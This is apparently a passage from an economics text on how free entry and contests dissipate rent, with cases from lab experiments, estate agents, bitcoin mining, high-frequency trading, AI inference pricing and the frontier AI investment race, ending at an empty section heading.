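Suppose the capacity is ten and each unfilled place is worth $1 to every entrant. If five people enter, each gains $5, for a total of $25, but if ten enter, nobody gains anything. The arithmetic is the same as in a fishery with a margin of 10 − X. In many experiments of this kind, the average number of entrants is close to equilibrium, so entry dissipates nearly all the rent. This happens even though participants behave differently from one another and continue to do so with practice.

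Too many people can enter when one entrant takes the whole prize. In a laboratory market of this type, the equilibrium number of entrants was between 3 and 3.8 for any group size. On average, 4.1 people entered from groups of seven and 5.3 from groups of eleven.

Confidence also affects entry. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo compared markets that ranked entrants at random with markets that ranked them by their skill at a quiz or puzzle. More people entered when skill mattered, and profits were lower. Entry was especially high among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would help them, apparently because they forgot that the other volunteers were also likely to be skilled.

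Morgan and colleagues let participants choose between a contest and another source of income. In theory, both should have paid the same on average. More people entered when the prize was larger, as predicted, but the contest paid more than the alternative when the prize was large and less when it was small. Free entry therefore left some of the rent from the large prize, while people paid too much to compete for the small one.

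### How many people it takes to support another seller

Outside the laboratory, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss inferred the strength of competition from the number of sellers in small towns. In *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (1991), they studied 202 isolated American markets for doctors, dentists, pharmacists, plumbers and tyre dealers. They estimated the population needed to support one seller, two sellers and so on.

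If a second seller did not reduce prices, a town would need twice as many people to support two sellers as to support one. If it needs four times as many, each seller must be earning much less per resident. A town needed an estimated 880 or so people to support one doctor and about 3,490 to support two, so the population needed per doctor roughly doubled.

The table shows how much the required population per seller rises with each additional seller. For comparison, it includes a Cournot market in which demand grows with the population, and the logit model of restaurants with different menus. The logit model gives no figure for the second seller because it assumes everyone buys, so a monopolist could charge any price.

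| Market | Second seller | Third seller | Fourth seller | Fifth seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Pharmacists | 1.99 | 1.58 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| Tyre dealers | 1.81 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Plumbers | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Cournot model | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| Logit model | – | 1.33 | 1.13 | 1.07 |

Bresnahan and Reiss concluded that most of the change in competition occurs when the second or third seller enters, and that further entry has little effect once a market has three to five sellers. In the Cournot model, the fifth seller still reduces profit noticeably. The figures for pharmacists and tyre dealers look more like the logit model, in which markups soon stop falling but remain above zero.

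The method shows when profit per customer stops changing but doesn't measure its level. A ratio of one fits both perfect competition and a cartel that charges the same price however many members it has. Plumbers have a ratio of about one throughout, so either a lone plumber has little power over prices or several plumbers compete very little. Bresnahan and Reiss did not observe profits or waste. Their results are evidence that a seller in a market of a given size earns less as others enter, but not that total profit vanishes.

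### Estate agents

American estate agents are a better case for measuring waste, because their commission has traditionally been about 6 per cent of the sale price. A house that costs twice as much brings in twice the commission, although it may take no more work to sell.

Suppose a city sells 1,000 houses a year at $200,000 each, and people become agents as long as they can earn $60,000. Total commissions of $12 million then support 200 agents, who sell five houses each. If house prices double and the commission rate stays the same, the city will have 400 agents selling 2.5 houses each. Each agent still earns $60,000, but twice as many people now work to sell the same number of houses.

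Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti found this pattern in *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?* (2003), using American census data for 1980 and 1990. In cities where land became more expensive, a larger share of people worked as estate agents and each agent sold fewer houses per hour worked. The real wage of a typical agent did not change.

This result resembles the earlier example of a cartel that anyone can join, where entry uses up the profit without lowering the price. The rent disappears for agents as a group, and much of it is probably wasted because the extra agents could have done other work. The main doubt is whether agents in expensive cities provide better service, which Hsieh and Moretti could not fully rule out. Buyers there spent only slightly more time searching, which gives little sign of a large improvement in service, but homes did sell faster as prices rose.

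### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's public record. The winner receives new coins and transaction fees. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the computing power, as in the simplest contest. The number of new coins is public and has been 3.125 per block since April 2024, or about 450 a day.

Bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks to keep blocks roughly ten minutes apart, so more computing power does not produce more coins. Better computers therefore do not reduce total spending in equilibrium. If the cost of a calculation halves for everyone, miners perform twice as many calculations and spend as much as before for the same reward.

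Some miners can keep a profit because they pay less for electricity than others. Suppose five miners have costs of $4, $4.50, $5, $5.50 and $6 per unit of computing. Under the share function for unequal contestants, the reward per unit settles at $6.25, and the miners win 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent of the blocks. Together they keep 26 per cent of the total reward as profit. Anyone whose costs are above $6.25 stays out. Even if an unlimited number of miners with costs of $6 joined, the four cheaper ones would still keep about 21 per cent. Nick Arnosti and Matthew Weinberg used a model of this kind in *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (2022) to argue that small differences in cost lead to concentrated mining.

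A rough calculation suggests that miners dissipate most of the reward. The *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), based partly on a survey of mining firms, estimated electricity use at 138 terawatt-hours a year in mid-2024, and the median firm paid about $45 per megawatt-hour. That implies an annual electricity bill of about $6.2 billion. At the price then of about $62,000 a coin, a year of new coins was worth about $10.2 billion, so electricity alone used up about 60 per cent of the reward. The other 40 per cent had to cover computers, buildings and staff before anyone made a profit.

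The calculation cannot show whether total profit was close to zero, because it leaves out equipment costs and uses one electricity price for all miners. Some of the profit from cheap electricity may also go to the power company or landowner that supplies it. Not all the spending is wasted, since it makes the record more expensive to attack. But nothing in the contest makes miners stop at the amount of security users would choose to pay for.

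### High-frequency trading

High-frequency traders compete to react first when prices change. For example, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index trades in Chicago, and a fund that holds the same shares trades in New York. When the futures price jumps, the fund's price is briefly out of date, and whoever reaches New York first can trade at the old price. This race resembles an all-pay auction, because being slightly faster is enough to win and the losers have also paid for their equipment.

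In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found that the median duration of these arbitrage opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Traders' investment in speed shortened the opportunities but hardly changed the profit from each one, so competition could use up that profit only through the cost of getting faster.

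Stock exchange records usually include successful trades but not failed attempts. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill obtained both from the London Stock Exchange for *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They found about one race to trade first per minute for each large company's shares, most commonly lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race had a tiny prize, but races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that the prizes totaled roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

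Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses in these races. A few fast firms may therefore earn lasting profits, as the miners with cheap electricity do. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2019), Matthew Baron and colleagues found evidence for this in Swedish trading data. The fastest firms earned more, and firms that moved up the speed ranking improved their results.

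High-frequency traders' total revenue does appear to have fallen for a time. The research firm TABB Group estimated that their revenue from American shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to less than $1 billion in 2017. More competition could explain part of the drop, but markets were also much calmer in 2017, and calm markets offer fewer chances to trade on outdated prices.

None of these studies measured how much traders spent on speed, so they do not give a dissipation ratio. They do show that the races cost other investors money. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the races act like a tax of about 0.005 per cent on trading, and that a market design without them would reduce the cost of immediate trading by 17 per cent.

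## Are sellers of AI model services heading towards zero profit?

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Businesses usually buy it through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to a model and receive text back. They pay by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word.

Both model developers and hosts sell AI model services. Developers such as Anthropic and Google keep their main models closed, so nobody else can sell Claude, for example, without Anthropic's permission. Each closed developer therefore sells something that rivals cannot copy exactly. Others, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, release open models, which anyone can download and run. Hosts are companies that run these open models for paying customers, and those offering the same model come close to the textbook case of many sellers of one product.

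*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies both layers using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to hundreds of models through one connection. The table shows the paper's figures for late 2025, except for the price changes, which cover a longer period.

| | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Models listed so far | 434 | 217 |
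| Developers listed so far | 75 | 10 |
| Hosts per model | Often one, sometimes more than 20 | Usually one, at most five |
| Chance of a price change in a given week, weighted by use | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| Share of tokens | 25% | 75% |

OpenRouter handles just under 1 per cent of all inference, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers are disproportionately start-ups, and about half of its recent tokens went to programming. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so competition may be weaker in the rest of the market.

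### Many hosts, one model

Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025. The count includes every host that had ever appeared, so it shows how easily hosts enter but not how many survive. Only 14 open models had ten or more hosts, while 137 had one.

The market was growing at the same time. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that business spending on APIs rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. Hosting therefore looks more like the replicated market than the fixed one, so total profit need not shrink even if each host's profit does.

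If hosts sold the same service and customers saw every price, two hosts would be enough to push the price down to cost. But prices for the same model vary widely. Saturn Cloud's *Inference Provider Comparison Report* found that Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, cost between about 12 cents and $1.05 per million tokens, depending on the host. These services were not identical, since the cheapest ran the model at reduced numerical precision, which saves computing power but can change the answers.

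Hosts differ in other ways too. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosts of open models in the last quarter of 2025, when 24 of the 29 providers in their sample offered at least one DeepSeek model. List prices tended to cluster near the developer's official price, but speed, reliability and context length (the amount of text a model can handle at once) varied much more. A law firm with long documents cannot use a host with a short context length, however low its price, while a company that runs its jobs overnight may not care about speed. These differences can let hosts keep a markup even when they have many rivals.

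Better comparison tools could reduce that markup. Li and colleagues calculated that sending each request to a suitable host, instead of always using the developer's own service, would cut the cost of one Qwen model by 38 per cent and raise the average speed of a DeepSeek model by about 90 per cent. They did not test whether the answers would be equally good. If they are, software that chooses a host for each request will make it harder for hosts to charge more than their rivals for the same service.

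### How much market power hosts have

Demirer and colleagues estimated how a host's sales respond to its price by comparing hosts of the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between hosts. A 1 per cent higher price went with about 1.11 per cent fewer tokens sold, so the price elasticity was just above one.

The elasticity, ε, determines the most profitable markup. Suppose a host charges p, and an extra unit costs c to supply. Raising the price by 1 per cent brings in 1 per cent more on each unit sold, but the host loses ε per cent of its sales, and each lost unit was worth p − c. The gain and loss cancel out when

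(p − c)/p = 1/ε.

With an ε of 1.11, the markup would be 90 per cent of the price, so a host whose cost was 10 cents would charge about $1. If 20 equal hosts instead competed as in a Cournot market and total demand had an elasticity of one, each would face an ε of 20 and its markup would be 5 per cent of the price.

Such a large markup is hard to believe for companies that sell nearly the same service. The estimate measures how customers respond in the short run, and many may take weeks to switch after a price rise. It is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. At any value below one, a host could always make more money by raising its price. Prices may also respond to demand, a problem that Demirer and colleagues say they could not fully eliminate.

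Some of the measured response to price comes from OpenRouter's own software, which chooses a host partly by price unless the customer picks one. Customers who buy directly from a host may respond even less. The estimate also covers only open models, so it does not measure the market power of closed developers.

Company figures suggest smaller markups. In its reports *Fireworks AI* and *Together AI*, the research firm Sacra puts the gross margins of these two large hosts at about 50 per cent and 45 per cent respectively. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of the service. If all those costs rose in proportion to sales, a 50 per cent margin would match an elasticity of 2. However, Together AI's margin is a poor guide to the price of tokens because the company earns most of its revenue by renting out computer chips.

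Neither figure shows that hosts are profitable, since the margin must also pay for engineers, sales staff and software, and under free entry it may be just enough to cover them. Investors seem to expect lasting profits from Fireworks AI, which they valued at $17.5 billion in July 2026. But it is one of the most successful hosts, so its valuation is weak evidence about the other 89.

A host's profit also depends on how much of its capacity it sells. Suppose a host rents a chip for $2 an hour, and the chip can produce 5 million tokens an hour. At 40 cents per million tokens, the host breaks even if it sells them all. If it sells only half, it loses $1 an hour. Any extra sale that more than covers the cost of electricity reduces the loss, so hosts with idle chips have a reason to undercut each other, even below 40 cents. When chips are scarce, the price of tokens can rise above 40 cents, but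 the chip's owner can also charge more rent.

### Falling prices and falling costs

The number of developers offering language models has also grown, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's June 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Over the same period, prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years.

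Prices fall as more sellers enter a Cournot market, but they also fall when costs do, so lower prices alone don't show that sellers are keeping a smaller share of their revenue. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and cost $5 to supply, so sellers keep half of their revenue. If the price falls to $2, they still keep half if the cost falls to $1, but they keep a tenth if it falls only to $1.80 and three quarters if it falls to 50 cents.

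Costs have fallen a great deal. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) estimates that the productivity of inference rose about fourfold during 2024, almost entirely because of better technology. If input costs stayed the same, this would cut the cost of a token by about three quarters. Lower costs could therefore explain most of a large price fall without any increase in competition.

The same paper finds that prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, but did not fall steadily for the leading models. Open models are most common at the cheap end, so stronger competition may have reduced markups there. However, leading models increasingly write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes them a different and more expensive product, so the comparison is not a clean test of competition's effect.

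Customers have not been paying less per token on average. On OpenRouter, the average price during 2025 stayed near $1 per million tokens sent to a model and between about $2 and $4 per million tokens received. As old models became cheaper, customers moved to better ones. The OECD also notes that AI agents, which call a model many times to carry out long tasks, use far more tokens per task than a simple question does. A customer's bill can therefore rise while the price of each token falls, and the sellers' total profit may rise with it.

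### Why customers still pay for closed models

Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same score on standard tests. In the 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the gap at about 90 per cent. If the scores measured everything customers cared about, hardly anyone would buy a closed model.

Closed models kept most of the market. According to the 2025 paper's introduction, open models' share of tokens stayed below 30 per cent, but in the paper's weekly data it rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then returned to 25 per cent by December. Open models are the part of the market closest to the textbook case, but their share of spending is much smaller than their share of tokens. If open tokens sell for a tenth of the price of closed ones, a quarter of the tokens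 brings in only about 3 per cent of the money.

Customers may prefer closed models because the tests miss real differences in quality, or because they worry about privacy and support. Whatever the reason, open and closed models compete only weakly. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) groups each developer's models into cheap, middle and top tiers, and estimates how a price change for one group affects demand for the others. A 10 per cent rise in a group's price increased demand for another group of the same type, open or closed, by about 1.3 per cent on average, and demand for a group of the other type by less than 0.1 per cent.

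Lisk's method is less reliable for measuring markups. Individual models hardly ever changed price, so most of the price variation came from customers moving between models within a group or from models joining and leaving it. The estimated elasticity of a group's sales to its own price was −0.78, at which a seller maximizing its immediate profit would raise its price. The estimate changed to −1.10 when Lisk assumed a different market size, but the finding that open and closed models are poor substitutes barely changed.

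*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also concludes that closed developers have pricing power, because expensive models are used almost as much as cheap ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks because better models tend to cost more and attract more customers, which can hide the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues ignored differences between models, their estimate of price elasticity fell to 0.55, half of what they got by comparing hosts of the same model.

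Closed models are imperfect substitutes for each other too. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while leading models from OpenAI and Google were hardly affected. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) shows that by July 2026, list prices for leading models ranged from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens. Some of that range may reflect reliability. If each attempt uses the same number of tokens, a $25 model that finishes a job in one attempt is cheaper than a $12 model that needs three.

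Each developer therefore faces fewer rivals than the number of developers suggests. On OpenRouter, tokens for programming, health and marketing were about as concentrated as if two or three companies had split them equally. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", although the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years.

A leading position rarely lasts. The ten most used models of December 2025 handled about 60 per cent of tokens, and none of them existed in February of that year. Developers of closed models usually don't change a model's price after release, so they lose profit on an ageing model mainly because customers leave for a newer one. To keep earning a markup, they have to keep releasing better models.

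### Who captures the value

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo argue that model developers are caught between customers who can easily leave and suppliers with great market power, and they expect most of the profit from AI to go to other companies. A business can change its AI model by editing a few settings, whereas a social network can keep its users because their friends are there. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

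Customers do not necessarily switch often, even when switching is easy. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, slightly more than half of firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others did nearly all their work with one. These firms may have found the model that suited them best. A developer whose model is better for the job can charge more than its rivals even without lock-in.

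Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that open models put a ceiling on prices. They compare MiniMax M2.5, an open model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $25. But the ceiling is the price of the open model plus whatever the closed model's advantages are worth to the customer. Suppose a programming task uses 2 million output tokens, which cost $2.30 with the open model and $50 with the closed one. If the closed model saves half an hour of work by a programmer who costs $100 an hour, the $50 saved slightly exceeds the $47.70 difference in price.

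The price ceiling falls as open models improve. According to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), the best open model in August 2026 scored about as well as GPT-5.2 had six months earlier. If that lag persists, a developer has roughly half a year to charge a high price for a new ability before a cheap substitute appears. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that models have been able to do for some time, such as routine translation.

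So far, the leading closed developers do not seem to be selling inference at cost. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's gross margin at roughly 50 per cent in mid-2026 and reports that the company projected 77 per cent by 2028. Sacra's calculation that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure supports a margin of about 50 per cent. Because that spending covered more than serving customers, the computing needed to serve them took at most 58 per cent of revenue. That left at least 42 per cent for everything else, including developing new models, which could still use up the profit.

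The evidence about suppliers gives more support to Garicano and Saa-Requejo. The OECD reports that Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for AI chips in 2023. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, has limited capacity. AI chips used 9 per cent of the output of one of its leading production processes in 2025, and forecasters expected them to use 60 per cent in 2026. When an essential input is this scarce, its owner can take much of the profit that its customers would otherwise keep after competing with each other, as the owners of springs could in the water market.

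Garicano and Saa-Requejo weaken this point themselves by explaining that Nvidia and TSMC ration their products instead of charging as much as buyers would pay. A company with a long contract at a low price therefore keeps part of the rent from scarce chips, while one that needs more computing at short notice has to pay more. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its computing and infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio then fell, which Anthropic attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing.

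They also expect companies that reorganise their work around AI to capture much of the value, because most organisations lack the right procedures and data rather than a cleverer model. That is plausible for a company whose rivals cannot do the same. But if every accounting firm in a city can rent the same model and learn to use it equally well, competition will lower their fees, and most of the gain will go to their clients.

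## Does the race to build frontier AI use up its own prize?

Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable models of their time, spend heavily before a new model earns anything. When one company releases a better model, its rivals' models lose value. AI development therefore resembles a contest in which the prize is future revenue. According to *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned to invest roughly $700 billion in AI in 2026. Google's share was $185 billion, more than its entire 2025 cash flow of $165 billion.

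Nobody knows how large the prize will be, so nobody can yet calculate a dissipation ratio for AI development. Economists have instead modelled how much companies would spend on the race.

### An investment race with a few winners

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a contest in which firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring most of the revenue. A firm that invests more improves its own chance of winning one of these positions but reduces its rivals' chances. Because each firm ignores this loss to its rivals, the firms together invest more than the technology's benefits to society justify.

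Firms make the problem worse by rushing to invest for a head start before they know how productive the technology will be. Many also borrow, or raise money from companies they do business with, which lets them invest more than they could from their own earnings.

If revenue then falls short, indebted firms may have to sell their equipment. AI hardware has few other uses, so the most likely buyers are other AI firms, which may be short of money too. A firm that borrowed $6 billion to buy $10 billion of chips could repay its lenders if the chips still sold for $7 billion, but not if several rivals were selling at once and the price fell to $3 billion. One firm's failure can also spread to others that own part of it or depend on its orders.

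Rungcharoenkitkul estimates from company accounts and disclosed deals that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, and about three times where demand is less elastic. A likely reason is that when demand is inelastic, extra computing capacity mostly lowers prices without attracting much new use. The extra capacity adds little value for society, but a company can still profit by taking customers from a rival.

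These estimates are for the current industry, so they do not show how much another competitor would add. On market structure, *The AI investment race* finds that contagion spreads more easily when the financial links between firms are more concentrated.

### Over-investment and lost profit

Firms can invest 1.5 times the efficient amount and still earn rent. Suppose each firm receives revenue in proportion to its investment, and customers pay the full value of what they get. The efficient total investment then also maximizes the firms' combined profit, and the equilibrium condition is the same as for a shared fishery. The table compares two cases. In the first, the return on each dollar falls in a straight line as total investment grows. In the second, total revenue grows with the square root of total investment, so doubling revenue takes four times the investment.

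| Firms | Straight line: investment relative to efficient level | Straight line: share of maximum profit kept | Square root: investment relative to efficient level | Square root: share of maximum profit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 89% | 2.25 | 75% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 75% | 2.78 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 64% | 3.06 | 44% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 33% | 3.61 | 19% |
| Limit | 2.00 | 0% | 4.00 | 0% |

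In the first case, three firms invest 1.5 times the efficient amount and keep three quarters of the profit they could have made together. In the second, four firms invest about three times the efficient amount and still keep 44 per cent.

Firms can also lose their whole rent without investing too much. If a data centre costs $10 billion and brings in $10 billion, its owner makes no profit. But if customers would have paid another $5 billion for the service, society is $5 billion better off.

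BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) estimates something closer to total profit: the AI sector's revenue minus its capital expenditure and debt payments. It uses the same kind of contest model and considers total investment of about $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. The surplus falls as investment rises, and could become negative if productivity is half as high as expected and investors withdraw part of their financing. Whether the race uses up the prize therefore depends partly on how well the technology works, which firms cannot know when they invest.

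Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, conclude instead that too little is invested in developing new models. When a developer improves its model, customers gain something they do not pay for, while rivals lose business. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the rivals' loss is three quarters of the customers' gain. An improvement that gave customers an extra $100 million would therefore cost rivals $75 million, leaving a net gain to others of $25 million that the developer does not take into account.

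This result assumes logit demand and holds developers' strategies fixed, so it leaves out any extra spending by rivals trying to catch up. Companies may also build too many data centres while spending too little on the models that run in them.

### When staying out does not avoid the loss

In the contests described so far, a player can avoid any loss by staying out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a race in which a player who stays out can still suffer a loss. Firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people.

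Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race.

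A simplified example shows why. Let p be the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe, V the winner's gain if it does not, and D the loss to each firm if it does, whether or not that firm built the AGI. Reaching AGI first is worth

(1 − p) × V − p × D,

while letting a rival get there first is worth −p × D. Winning has a positive value only if p is below V/(V + D).

Suppose V is $100 billion and D is $300 billion, so the threshold is 25 per cent. If four firms compete and the risk is 20 per cent, winning is worth $20 billion. If ten firms cut more corners and the risk rises to 30 per cent, winning is worth −$20 billion. But losing to a rival at that risk is worth −$90 billion, so each firm would still rather win. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

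With ten equally matched firms, each has an expected payoff of −$83 billion before spending anything. If a firm left the race and the risk stayed the same, its expected payoff would be −$90 billion. The usual reasoning that no firm does worse than it would by staying out still applies, but staying out is no longer worth zero. Each firm would spend up to $7 billion to remain in the race, so competition could use up the expected prize on top of the losses from a catastrophe.

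The argument depends on how much one firm's departure would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the example, a firm would do better to leave if that lowered the risk by more than about 2.3 percentage points. A firm that thinks it would be more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to stay, because it expects to lower the risk by winning.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two players deciding when to deploy AGI. They race to deploy it even when its expected value is negative, and they do so in a wider range of cases when the catastrophe is larger. Likewise, in the example above, doubling D to $600 billion makes winning worth −$110 billion and losing −$180 billion, but the difference between them is still $70 billion. But a larger D gives firms more reason to spend on safety, if they can tolerate the delay.

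The paper places the current AI race within this range, but this claim is much less certain than the theorem because it depends on estimates of how valuable AGI would be and how much damage it might do.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, whereas in a Cournot market, when one spring owner sells less water, the others sell more. The shared slowdown can leave all the firms better off. Limiting the firms' resources is less reliable. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they also make it safer, because firms spend some of the extra money on safety.

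### How long a lead lasts

A developer's profit also depends on how long it can earn money from a model before rivals overtake it. Zhang and colleagues measured this using weekly OpenRouter marketplace data from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 per cent in its first year. Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of the lost share.

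Suppose a model earns $1 billion in its first quarter after launch, and its market share then halves every quarter. In a market of constant size, it earns $2 billion in total. If it cost $2.5 billion to develop, the developer loses money even though the model was once the best available. But if the market doubles in size every quarter, the model keeps earning $1 billion a quarter and recovers its cost in the third quarter.

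OpenRouter's revenue did grow at nearly that pace, increasing about twelvefold during a typical leading model's first year. As a result, the median leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than it had soon after launch. That figure is probably too favourable, because OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than the largest developers' total revenue. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the fall would have been 67 to 78 per cent.

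Leading AI models lose share faster in some uses than in others. They lost half their share of programming in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in seven months, but none in translation. In Zhang and colleagues' estimated model, an AI model's share declines at a rate equal to the growth in rivals' capability multiplied by how strongly customers respond to capability. Programmers apparently care more than translators about having the newest model.

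A developer also learns things from one model that help it build the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this accumulated capability loses about 40 to 50 per cent of its value a year, much less than the 96 per cent for a single model. A company that paused for a year would lose most of the value of its current model but only about half of its ability to build a competitive new one.

A developer can catch up with its rivals without its model becoming interchangeable with theirs. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied rankings based on which of two models people prefer. They found that developers improved most in the areas where they trailed, and that more models now compete near the top. But developers kept particular strengths, and use became more widely spread among them. Such differences can preserve a markup, as different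 menus do for restaurants.

In the theoretical model, a developer's payoff is its average win rate against the others minus the cost of its investment. If all developers are identical and compete on one capability, each wins half its comparisons however many rivals it has, and the gain from another dollar of investment does not depend on their number either. Adding developers therefore changes neither investment nor payoffs. Revenue per developer can still fall, because developers share what customers spend, and ten of them cannot each collect half. More developers at the top of a leaderboard can therefore reduce profit even if everyone's win rate stays the same.

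### What company accounts show

Anthropic's accounts, which the company published in preparation for selling shares to the public, show how revenue and spending can rise together. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives the main figures:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
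| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Those charges came to $2 billion in the third quarter, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit. But the margins imply that adjusted profit rose by only about $350 million on $5.4 billion of extra revenue, or roughly 6 cents per extra dollar. Expensive short-term computing accounted for much of the lower margin, and lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

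Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is a poor measure of rent dissipation, because most of it came from notes that investors can convert into shares. As the notes rose in value, the company's recorded liability grew.

Even a real operating loss would not show that competition had used up the rent, because developers pay for a model before they earn money from it. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on its first model in one year and earns $15 billion from it, after running costs, in the next. If spending and earnings both triple with each yearly model, the developer spends $30 billion on a new model in the second year and reports a loss of $15 billion, although every model earns 50 per cent more than it costs.

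The developer's total profit then depends heavily on the last and largest investment. The first two models make a combined profit of $20 billion. If the third costs $90 billion but brings in only $60 billion, the developer loses $10 billion overall.

Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments will be worthwhile if sales keep growing fast. If growth stops, Anthropic may be unable to avoid a loss by leaving the contest, whereas a player in the basic theory can leave before spending anything.

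Cloud companies' accounts can also be wrong in the other direction, by overstating early profits. These companies usually spread the cost of AI chips over five or six years, which some investors think is too long. A company that buys $60 billion of chips may record a cost of $10 billion a year for six years. If the chips are worth nothing after three years, the true cost was $20 billion a year.

### The suppliers' share

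Some of the money that developers spend on the race becomes profit for suppliers, so it is not all wasted. Nvidia has recently kept more than half of its revenue as net profit, so a good part of the rent that AI companies lose by competing seems to go to their chip supplier.

Suppliers also invest in their customers, which makes the suppliers' profits harder to interpret. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, found that 55 per cent of the money invested in AI firms between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. Deals in which the investor and the company also had a supply relationship made up 46 per cent of the value of deals between AI firms.

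For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in a developer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chipmaker records a profit of $6 billion, but it has only received its own money back and a stake in the developer. If the developer fails, the stake is worthless and the chipmaker has lost the $4 billion it spent making the chips. Frost and colleagues note that there can be good reasons for such deals, such as securing scarce supplies, but they mean some of the suppliers' profit still depends on the outcome of the race.

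### A handful of unequal firms

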